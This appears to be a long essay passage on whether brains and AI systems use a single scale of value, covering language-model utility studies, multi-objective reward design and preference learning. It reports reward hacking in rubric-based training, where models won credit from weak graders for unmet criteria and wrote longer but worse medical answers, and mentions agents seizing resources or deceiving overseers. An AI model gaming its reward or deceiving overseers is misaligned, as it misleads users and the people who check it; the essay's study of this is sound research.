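Engineers can build all four designs. Finding a common scale in an animal would rule out the two on the right for that animal, but it wouldn't show whether the animal had learned from one reward or several.

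### One body

Another argument for a common currency, which doesn't depend on brain recordings, is that an animal has only one body, so it can't walk to the feeder and the water spout at the same time. In 1975, the zoologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly called this bottleneck the behavioural final common path. Hunger, thirst and fear can call for different movements, so it can seem that something must put them on one scale to choose between them.

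But having one body forces an animal only to do one thing at a time. Suppose a rat freezes if it sees a hawk, drinks if it is thirsty and sees no hawk, and otherwise eats. When it is thirsty and sees a hawk, we can rank its actions as freezing, then drinking, then eating. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 express this ranking, but so do 1,000, 2 and 1.

The sizes of the numbers matter only when the rat has to weigh risks. Suppose it hears a rustle that has a 1 per cent chance of being a hawk, and freezing would mean missing a drink. If an attack is 10 times as bad as missing a drink, the rat should keep drinking, because 0.01 × 10 is less than 1. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad, it should freeze. A cardinal scale would help the rat get this right, but the rat could also survive with a simple rule, such as freezing at every loud rustle. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making*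 sets out to answer critics of the common-currency hypothesis, who argue that several pathways to action bypass value.

Having only one body doesn't even guarantee that an animal ranks its options consistently. A rat could choose drinking over eating, eating over sleeping, and sleeping over drinking whenever it had two of these options, and still do one thing at a time. Such a rat might waste energy going round in circles, so evolution could favour a consistent ranking because it works better, even though having one body doesn't require it.

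The one-body argument is also about actions, whereas most of the OFC evidence is about goods. *The utility of goods or actions?* (Petracca, 2022) describes a long dispute over which of these the brain values. In early experiments by Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher, monkeys chose juice by moving their eyes, and neurons in the parietal cortex tracked the probability and size of the reward. Each neuron responded only to certain locations, so the monkeys seemed to be comparing eye movements. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that value signals in the OFC don't depend on movement, which persuaded many researchers that the brain compares the goods themselves.

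Petracca objects that ordinary choices involve action throughout. A diner choosing between two wines might pick up both bottles, read the labels and hold them to the light before deciding. If the brain partly compares actions, it could be comparing something more like the weights of a policy than the values of the two wines.

Many artificial agents don't have a single body that forces them to choose between tasks. A company can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, with one booking a flight while others write code. Although each copy produces only one word at a time, the copies never have to weigh booking the flight against writing the code.

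### Utility that nothing computes

On Friedman's "as if" view, a utility function can describe someone's choices even if nothing inside them computes it. Behavioural economists have criticised this approach because they think a model that gets the psychology right will also predict choices better. But both sides can agree that a good fit to choices doesn't by itself show what mechanism produced them.

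Language models are an unusually exact example. To choose the next word, a model gives each candidate a number, called a logit, and a sampling rule turns these numbers into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that the model chooses exactly as if it added a random amount to each logit and took the largest total. Raising a setting called temperature makes the random amounts larger. If the only candidates are "tea", with a logit of 2, and "coffee", with a logit of 1, the model picks tea about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5.

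This would be true of any logits, even those of an untrained network, so it can't show that the model has a goal. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also found that the models' preferences depended on how the options were presented. A model might choose tea when the prompt lists tea first and coffee when it lists coffee first. Some utility function would describe each choice perfectly, but the model would have no stable preference between the two drinks.

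Philosophers of economics disagree about whether utility in the brain is more than a description of this kind. Glimcher defends what he calls "hard" utility, a quantity the brain really computes. Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, argues against looking for one. Petracca finds Fumagalli's case compelling and says it shows that neuroscience has made the concept of utility looser rather than more precise. Petracca adds that choices based on moral values don't seem to involve the OFC signal, which would make that signal a poor candidate for a utility that covers everything a person cares about.

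Glimcher's side has some support from experiments in which stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex changes what monkeys choose. If the value scale were only a description of their choices, there would be nothing in the brain to stimulate. But even if Glimcher is right, that would establish only that the brain's scale is real, not whether a single reward produced it.

### Checking the inference in language models

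Nobody knows exactly what reward trained an animal, so it is hard to check whether the animal's internal scale reveals that reward. But developers know how they trained their language models, first to predict human-written text and then to give answers that people or programs judge to be good.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and adjusted these to match the model's choices as closely as possible using the formula

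$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and a variance of 0.5 each, the formula predicts that the model will choose the better one 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that a single scale of utility fitted the preferences of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and that the chance of finding a circular preference fell below 1 per cent in the largest. They also predicted these utilities from the models' internal activity, using simple formulas called linear probes. By the standards of much of the OFC literature, this would count as evidence for a common currency.

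Yet a training reward probably didn't produce some of these utilities. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, a preference its developer is unlikely to have rewarded. Its choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do, whereas a constant discount factor would give an exponential one. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had utilities more similar to one another's, and suggest that overlapping training text is the reason. If so, the models could have acquired much of their scale of value by imitating human writers.

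Later studies cast doubt on how coherent these preferences are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) produced seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. The models passed only if, against a given outcome, they never chose a better version less often than a worse one. This test is very strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 passed in only 41 per cent of cases, or 59 per cent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed in 54 per cent without reasoning and 74 per cent with it, so the results don't suggest that coherence always grows with size.

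The preferences may not motivate the models either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94 per cent of seven models' choices on new pairs. They then told the models that if their essay, translation or other work was judged the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to do well, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, so they had room to improve. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but outcomes that were clearly harmful did make their work worse.

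The best evidence for an internal scale that drives choices comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They found a direction in the internal activity of Google's Gemma-3-27B that predicted which tasks the model would choose. When they pushed the activity for one task up this direction and the activity for the other down, the chance that the model chose the first task rose to about 99 per cent. The opposite push reduced it to about 1 per cent.

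Williams calls this the strongest evidence so far of something like a decision-phase currency in a language model, but notes that removing the direction barely changed Gemma's ordinary choices and that steering had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The OFC is puzzling in a similar way, since stimulating it can change choices but silencing it often doesn't.

Gilg and colleagues also found that the scale depends on the character the model is playing. When Gemma played its usual helpful assistant, its scores on this direction were higher for benign tasks than for harmful ones. When they told it to play an evil character, the order reversed. The model's training was the same in both cases, so a researcher who saw only the evil character's scale would misjudge what the developers had encouraged.

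### Guessing a known training goal

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, tested an internal scale against preferences they had trained themselves. They first found an axis in the activity of Qwen3-8B along which readings rise once the model has satisfied a user's hidden scoring rule. They then trained 50 versions of the model to prefer one word each, such as "grapefruit", over a few alternatives. Before this training, the target word scored highest on the axis 21 per cent of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, it did so 36 per cent of the time, so the highest-scoring word was still usually a different one.

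Raising an option's score on the axis didn't make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable each option is. The axis is therefore more like V, the expected success from the present situation, than a currency for comparing options.

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained a model in a maze of emojis with no obvious good or bad associations, rewarding it for stepping on one emoji and punishing it for stepping on another. After training, the model's patterns of activity for rewarded and punished moves pointed in nearly opposite directions. Pushing its activity towards the punished pattern made it doubt its answers, refuse requests and keep abandoning its reasoning, even on tasks unrelated to the maze.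 Han and colleagues call the axis between the two patterns a "functional welfare axis", meaning an estimate of how well or badly the model is doing at its goals. They make no claims about whether the model feels anything.

The axis existed before any training on the maze reward. Han and colleagues saw the same effects when they pushed along it in models that had never been trained on the maze. The effects also largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy correct examples, replaced reinforcement learning, so the axis can't be used to tell whether a model was trained on a scalar reward or on examples.

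Han and colleagues compare their axis to the common currency of neuroeconomics. Williams replies that a decision-phase currency would need separate amounts for different options, which Han and colleagues did not find. Williams adds that a model would learn from a learning-phase currency, but they found no evidence that the model learns from its position on the axis. The maze reward changed the network's weights from outside, so the model didn't need an internal record of the reward to learn.

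Williams proposes a test for a learning-phase currency. An untrained model would explore the maze without written feedback. After each move, experimenters would push its activity along the axis to match that move's reward, strongly up for Gold and strongly down for Mold. They would then stop pushing and see whether the model kept seeking Gold and avoiding Mold. If the pushes were reversed, the model should later seek Mold and avoid Gold.

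Success would show that a language model can use the axis as a reward signal within a conversation. It wouldn't show that the model had been trained on a single reward, because the axis could have come from predicting text about people who succeed and fail. A better way to test whether a scale's origin can be inferred from the scale itself would be to train similar agents, some on one reward and others on several, and ask researchers to tell the two groups apart using only the agents' internal activity.

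Language models are useful counterexamples because they show that a network can acquire a value-like scale without learning it from a matching reward. However, they are poor substitutes for brains, and their scales may partly copy those of the people who wrote their training text.

### Evolution as a designer of rewards

To explain why animals pursue food and warmth instead of fitness itself, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed in 2009 that we treat evolution as a search for the best reward function:

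$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h_r)\right]$$

Here $h_r$ is the life history of an animal that learns from reward $r$, and $F$ is the resulting fitness. The search tries each reward in many simulated lives and keeps the one with the highest average fitness. The winning reward doesn't have to resemble fitness, because it is chosen for how well it helps an animal with limited time and ability learn to behave well.

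In one simulation from this line of work, an animal's fitness depended only on how often it was not hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. An animal rewarded only for eating would have to discover by accident that drinking makes eating possible. The best reward function also rewarded the animal for not being thirsty, even though thirst had no direct effect on fitness.

This undermines the inference from fitness to scalar reward, since animals could evolve rewards for many things that all serve the single objective of fitness. But it doesn't favour vector reward, because the simulated animal still received its reward as a single number, which depended on both hunger and thirst.

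A design that evolution produced could also be an accident of history. Vertebrates and octopuses evolved eyes with lenses independently, which suggests that a lens is a good way to form an image. Vertebrate eyes also have a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina, but octopus eyes don't, so a good eye doesn't need one. To show that a common currency is a good design rather than an accident, researchers would need to find it in animals whose complex brains evolved separately. Monkeys, mice and people can't provide that evidence, because they inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor.

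### Do machines have the same problem?

Some machines have problems much like an animal's. A delivery robot has to finish its rounds without running out of charge or overheating, and its needs for charge and cooling change over the day as hunger and thirst do. But a language model that answers questions has no battery to manage, it can learn from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and many copies of it can run at once.

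Brains and programs also have different resource limits. A brain that sent a separate teaching signal for every need might require more neurons and wiring, while a program can store a hundred rewards in a list using very little memory. If brains use a single signal to save wiring, engineers would have little reason to copy them.

Designers also want things that evolution never selected for. They usually want an agent to serve other people's goals and to accept changes to its own, whereas an animal's drives helped its ancestors reproduce. A reward system that works very well for an animal could therefore be a bad way to build a machine that its owners can correct.

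### What brain evidence can be used for

Brain evidence can prove that a design is possible even if we don't know why it evolved. If an animal chooses well using a common scale, such a scale can work. But this adds little to what we know about reward design, because engineers have already built agents with scalar rewards, with vector rewards and without stored values.

Facts about brains can also give engineers designs to try. Dulberg and colleagues' team of learners and the Reward Bases agent were both inspired by animals with several needs. Such an idea only has to be promising, because engineers can test it directly, and the results then matter more than whether the brain works the same way.

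Brain evidence can count more strongly against a claim about all intelligence than against one about machines alone. Silver and colleagues apply their reward-is-enough hypothesis to animals as well as machines, so an animal whose abilities didn't develop to serve a single reward would be a counterexample, even if machines work differently. The separate dopamine responses to swallowed food and water are relevant to this claim, but the dispute over value in the OFC mostly isn't. The more modest claim that scalar reward is enough to make a machine intelligent could be true whatever we discover about brains.

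The evidence is most directly useful for describing the people an AI system is supposed to serve. If someone's scale of value shifts with the options in front of them, a program that assumes a fixed scale will get their preferences wrong. This is true whether the program learned from one reward, several or none.

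## Should AI designers specify one reward or several?

Designers of language models usually write down several criteria and train the model on one number computed from them. Recent experiments suggest that the formula for combining the criteria matters a great deal, and some of the better formulas still produce a single number. Keeping the criteria separate for longer mainly helps people who later need to check or change the trade-off between them. Brain evidence adds little to either point.

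### How several criteria become one reward

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its score becomes the reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single reward or a yes-or-no label as the standard way to encode preferences. If one answer is more accurate and the other is kinder, each person has to decide how much each quality matters before choosing, and nobody records how they weighed the two.

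A rubric makes the criteria explicit. It is a checklist for judging an answer, and another language model usually does the checking. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the basic formula as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $s$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Designers can add other rewards in the same way. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains models to write research reports. It combines a rubric score with rewards for format, citations and use of search tools, and gives the rubric the largest weight.

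A designer can also set a limit instead of a weight. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists this method, called Lagrangian relaxation, among the common ways to handle several rewards. Suppose at most 1 per cent of a model's answers may be harmful. Training includes a penalty for harmful answers, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weight λ on that penalty:

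$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\text{harm rate} - \text{limit})\bigr)$$

If λ is 0.5, the step size η is 10 and 3 per cent of answers are harmful, λ rises to 0.7. If the harm rate then falls to 0.5 per cent, λ drops to 0.65.

Other methods leave the trade-off until after training. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a single network with several output heads that together approximate the Pareto front. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), Liang, Zhong and colleagues train one policy for each reward. The policies share a network and differ in a short learned prefix. To choose each word, the system combines the policies by taking a weighted sum of their logits.

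Suppose a policy trained to be useful gives "Sure" a logit of 2 and "Sorry" a logit of 0, while a policy trained to be harmless gives them 0 and 3. With equal weights, the totals are 1 and 1.5, so the model picks "Sorry" about 62 per cent of the time. If usefulness gets a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, the totals are 1.4 and 0.9, and the model picks "Sure" 62 per cent of the time. (The full method also subtracts the logits of a policy trained to fail.)

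All of these methods scalarise somewhere:

| Method | Where the criteria become one number | Who sets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One learned reward model | In each person's judgement of which answer is better | The people judging, without stating them |
| A rubric or several reward models, added together | In a formula applied to the scores | The designer, or a model that writes the rubric |
| A constraint | In a weighted sum that changes during training | An algorithm, to meet the designer's limit |
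| Policies combined after training | In the choice of each word | Whoever runs the model |

Developers can use different rewards for different tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a family of its models, describes using programs and test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model and had the model itself grade answers using rubrics. It trained specialists on rewards for their own fields, then used distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others, instead of a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. DeepSeek trained the specialists with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which still requires one score per answer.

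### Adding first or normalising first

GRPO normalises each answer's score against those of other answers to the same question. Designers with several criteria usually add the scores before normalising. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that this can hide how good an answer was. If one of two answers meets neither of two criteria, the other gets the same advantage whether it meets one or both. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves in general that adding first makes any two sets of scores with the same weighted total indistinguishable.

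Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company NVIDIA, instead normalise each criterion separately and then add the results. This can change which answers the model learns from most, as in this group of four:

| Answer | Correct | Well formatted | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but untidy | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Tidy but wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
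| Tidy but wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Untidy and wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Adding the two rewards before normalising treats the correct answer and the tidy ones as equally good. Normalising each reward first favours the correct answer, but only because the two criteria happened to have different pass rates. With this method, a criterion counts for more the further its pass rate is from half. For example, if 8 of 16 answers are correct and 15 are well formatted, the normalised gap between right and wrong answers is 2, while the gap between tidy and untidy ones is about 4.1. The model would learn more from one formatting mistake than from one wrong answer, although the designer gave the two criteria equal weight.

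Normalising each reward separately doesn't always recover the information lost by adding them, either. Liu and colleagues mention three answers that each meet exactly one of two criteria. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. They say their method would give non-zero advantages here. It does for each criterion, but each answer's two advantages are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

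The method usually helped. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Over five runs, the new method averaged 32.8 per cent accuracy and 80.7 per cent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 and 76.3 per cent for ordinary GRPO. They also trained three models to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across five sets of problems, the new method was more accurate in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in 4 and tied in 1. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

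Liang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the benefit of normalising rewards before adding them depends on the task. For a model learning to use tools, normalising first raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 64 to 94 per cent. On science questions, the combined score for accuracy and format rose from 41.4 to 45.0 for one model, but barely changed for another and fell slightly for a third. On helpfulness and safety, normalising first was no better.

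*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from one group's training runs, reports four attempts to normalise rewards separately, none of which beat the group's existing scalar reward. One version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this isn't a clean test. But the group's conclusion, that normalising every reward had weakened the priority of correctness, fits the arithmetic above. The group recommended giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

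Liu and colleagues also tested this kind of gate, rewarding brevity only in correct answers. Without the gate, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model wrote overlong answers to problems from AIME, an American maths competition, because keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. With the gate and separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, but remained well below the 85.6 per cent recorded before training.

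A gated reward is still a scalar. For example, a correct short answer gets 2, a correct long one gets 1, and a wrong answer of any length gets 0. This is good evidence that a designer can express a priority better by changing the formula than by adjusting weights in a sum. The gains are modest, though. For comparison, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes nearly all of that model's improvement to better training data and practice environments, with no new training algorithm.

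### A longer checklist can make answers worse

Adding criteria lets a model make up for one serious failure with many small successes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a reward that added up rubric criteria. They then measured "coverage", the score on a detailed checklist like those used in training, and "appropriateness", the score on separate criteria from physicians about the decisions that mattered most. A language model did the grading. The researchers also tried other ways of turning the training criteria into a reward:

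| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added together | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Criteria added, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group is met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral to a doctor in a long text.

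The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording could change it.

Grouping criteria reduces the reward for improving only on the easy ones. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 0.1 each, and a model meets a hard one 10 per cent of the time and an easy one 50 per cent of the time. If it learns to meet the easy one every time, its expected reward under a plain sum rises by 0.05. If the two criteria form a group that earns its combined reward of 0.2 only when both are met, and the model's chances of meeting them are independent, the expected reward rises by only 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. The model has to improve on the hard criterion to gain much from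 the group.

These results count against simple sums but not against scalar reward, since every reward in the table is one number. In the final row, one overall judgement of the checklist did at least as well as grouping, which weakens the idea that finer criteria make a better reward. None of the rewards restored the original model's level of appropriateness. Training the model to imitate good example answers, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3.

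*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways a model can exploit a rubric. One is to get credit from a weak grading model for criteria it hasn't met. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training with a weak grader. With a better grader, this share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

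The model could also satisfy the rubric while getting worse in ways the rubric didn't cover. After the model was trained with the better grader, judges using the rubric preferred its medical answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and 9 per cent to avoiding errors and other faults.

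Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal across three runs. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to what rubrics leave out, while the later paper attributes it to the way designers add criteria together. Both explanations are probably partly right, since grouping the same criteria recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness.

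### What separate rewards offer

Vamplew and colleagues argue for vector rewards partly for safety reasons. Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that gets 1 point for every round pebble it collects, and suggested it might learn to use tools, persuade people and even build a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They think an agent should also have objectives such as safety, so that its behaviour doesn't depend entirely on one flawed measure.

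A second objective helps only if the agent combines it well with the first. Suppose an agent earns one point per pebble and loses 1,000 points for each person injured. If it adds the two scores, it gains 9,000 points by opening a quarry that yields 10,000 pebbles but injures one worker. A strict safety limit would stop it, but the agent might then exploit a flaw in how the designer measured injuries. Adding more measures doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the model exploited the medical rubrics despite their many criteria. However, separate scores make some of these failures easier to notice, as when completeness rises while accuracy falls.

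Vamplew and colleagues have a stronger case for being able to change the trade-off later. Engineers designing a self-driving car have to balance travel time, energy use and harm to people, animals and property. Vamplew and colleagues note that these engineers are usually not experts in ethics or law, and may not be responsible for how others use the car. With a fixed scalar reward, the engineers have to choose the weights before anyone has seen the resulting behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues instead propose that the system learn a set of policies for different trade-offs. A responsible person can then choose one, review what happens and switch to another if the results are bad.

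Liang and colleagues showed that something like this can work in a language model. In a tool-use test with rewards for correctness, format and length of reasoning, they gave one policy a weight of 0.55 and the others 0.25 each. The model did best on whichever measure had the larger weight, without any retraining.

The method also worked well for training. On science questions, three small models trained with it scored 62.7, 65.9 and 69.3 for accuracy and format combined, while the best alternatives scored 45.0, 63.3 and 68.7. (The paper reports 71.3 for the second model, but this doesn't match the component scores.) Most of the first model's large gain came from following the required format. Computation and memory use grow with the number of rewards, and all the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so it isn't clear how well the method would work for a much larger model.

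Adjustable weights don't completely remove the need for training. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a newly discovered objective may require changes to the system itself. Adjustable weights also create a risk that users will turn down the weight on harmlessness, so a developer would probably have to restrict its range.

Vamplew and colleagues also want agents to explain their decisions in terms of trade-offs. A car that stores separate estimates of delay and risk could report that it took a side road because this cut the risk of a collision, although it added four minutes, and that it would have stayed on the main road if time had mattered more. A car that stores only total values could report only that the side road scored higher. This benefit is harder to get from language models trained with GRPO, since they store no value estimates to report. Developers can record how each answer scored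 on each criterion, even if they train on the sum, but these scores don't explain why the model wrote the answer.

Separate estimates could also help an agent recognise when to ask for help. In Vamplew and colleagues' example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The system identifies it as an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, product damage and lost production. It could call a responsible person, or shut down safely if nobody answers. An agent with a single value estimate might also be uncertain, but it couldn't easily tell whether it was unsure what would happen to the parrot or unsure how much people cared about the parrot's safety. Only the second is a reason to ask someone about their priorities.

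If the parrot flies into the machinery, the system has to act without time to ask for guidance, and its action will favour some objectives over others whether or not anyone chose the weights. Vamplew and colleagues accept this and give their agent a rule for such decisions, such as a utility function. A vector reward therefore postpones the trade-off and makes it easier to inspect, but doesn't avoid it. They also concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways that people can't follow, so neither the vector reward nor the rule guarantees control.

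Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a special case, and warn that a solution to a specialised problem "does not usually generalise". Current practice partly supports this view. GRPO was designed for a single reward, and developers have used it with rubrics, gates and length limits by changing only how they compute that reward. But the argument is about the learning algorithm, and many of the failures above came from the formula that combined several criteria into one reward, which a better general-purpose algorithm would exploit more effectively if the formula were bad.

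For most language models, designers should specify several criteria and record a score for each, even if they train on one number. They should not simply add the scores when one failure should outweigh many small successes. Separate policies are worth the extra training when users have different priorities or when the people responsible expect to revise the trade-off.

### What the common-currency debate would change

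None of this advice depends on whether the brain has a common currency. Even if neuroscientists found one stable scale behind every human choice, adding up medical criteria would still have produced worse answers than grouping them. The scale wouldn't supply the weights either. A car designer couldn't use a precise exchange rate between food and water in a monkey's brain to decide how much delay to accept for a small reduction in the risk to pedestrians.

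If the common currency hypothesis were false, designers would lose one argument for building agents that compare stored values. This would make little difference to language models, which already learn policies without stored values. Someone building a robot with several needs might be more willing to try fixed priorities or competing controllers, but would still have to test these designs against a weighted sum. Evidence that animals learn about each need separately would help the robot's designer more than evidence about the scale animals use when choosing.

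The debate matters more for the human judgements that many rewards are based on. If people's scale of value shifts with the options they are given, a reward model's scores will partly depend on which answers people happened to compare. Training several reward models wouldn't help, because each would have the same problem.

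## What should value learning infer if people have no single scale of value?

A program that learns what people want needs an assumption about how their wants lead to their choices. Most programs assume that each person has a single hidden scale of value, but people's scales seem to shift with the options in front of them.

### From choices to a hidden number

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Since people make mistakes, the program also needs a rule for how often they choose badly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common rule, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice $c$ grows exponentially with its expected utility:

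$$P(c) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\bigr)$$

If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and if β is very large, they nearly always take the best option. Suppose someone walks home through a park on 73 per cent of days and along a road on the others. With β set to 1, the park route must be worth one unit more than the road. If the park route takes ten minutes longer and each extra minute lowers a route's value by 0.1 units, the program infers that being in the park is worth 2 units.

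Developers of language models more often ask people which of two answers is better. They then usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which is the same rule with two options and β set to 1:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u_A - u_B))}$$

Both methods allow for noise but assume that every option has a hidden score on one scale. This assumption rules out circular preferences like the flat buyer's.

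Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 per cent of the time. For a scalar reward to predict the first preference, the difference between the scores of A and B, $u_A - u_B$, must equal the log-odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The other two differences must also be about 0.85, so the three should add up to about 2.54. But they have to add up to zero, because the sum adds each score once and subtracts it once. More generally, Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a scalar reward can reproduce a set of comparisons exactly only if the log-odds around every cycle add up to zero.

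The fitting procedure still produces scores. If people compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict the right total number of wins for each option. Each option beats one rival 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, so it wins half its comparisons. Equal scores predict this, so the best fit gives all three options the same score. An AI system trained on these scores would treat people as indifferent, although they have a clear preference in every pair.

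The scores also depend on which pairs people see. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the best fit changes:

| Pair | People who prefer the first | Prediction, all pairs equally common | Prediction, A and B compared twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| B or C | 70% | 50% | 46% |
| C or A | 70% | 50% | 46% |

A now has the highest score, even though people prefer C to A as strongly as before.

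### Where cycles come from

A cycle in pooled data doesn't show that any one person lacks a single scale. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) notes that a group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A.

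Pooling people's comparisons can also hide their preferences. If half the people rank the options A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if nobody had a preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two answers can't identify the different types of people making them. Developers would need people to rank at least three answers at a time.

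Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared models left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. Cycles made up 4.2 per cent of the pattern in the votes, measured by squared log-odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average. A difference this large would be unlikely if a scalar model were correct (p = 0.008).

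But the cycles made the best scalar only slightly less accurate. It lost about 0.0034 bits per comparison, or 0.0013 after a correction for noise, compared with about 0.12 bits for the invented 70 per cent cycle. Xing also warns that pooling different users and questions could have created the cycles. Cycles therefore seem a minor problem for ranking whole models, though they could matter more for individual answers to contested questions.

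### Answers that depend on the question

People can also be inconsistent without having circular preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both pay a little under $4 on average.

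About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the 173 students, 127 always asked a higher price for the riskier bet in the pairs where they had chosen the safer one. The students rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), so they weren't simply indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explain that people setting a price for a bet start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the chance of winning influences them more. Lichtenstein later interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times. The student had priced that bet at 400 points each time, but had priced the riskier one higher, at 500, 650 and 550.

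In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result. They added incentives, controlled for 13 possible flaws and had economists run the experiment, but the reversals persisted. Similar reversals occur with delayed payments. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making*, people chose the smaller, sooner payment 74 per cent of the time but bid more for it only 31 per cent of the time.

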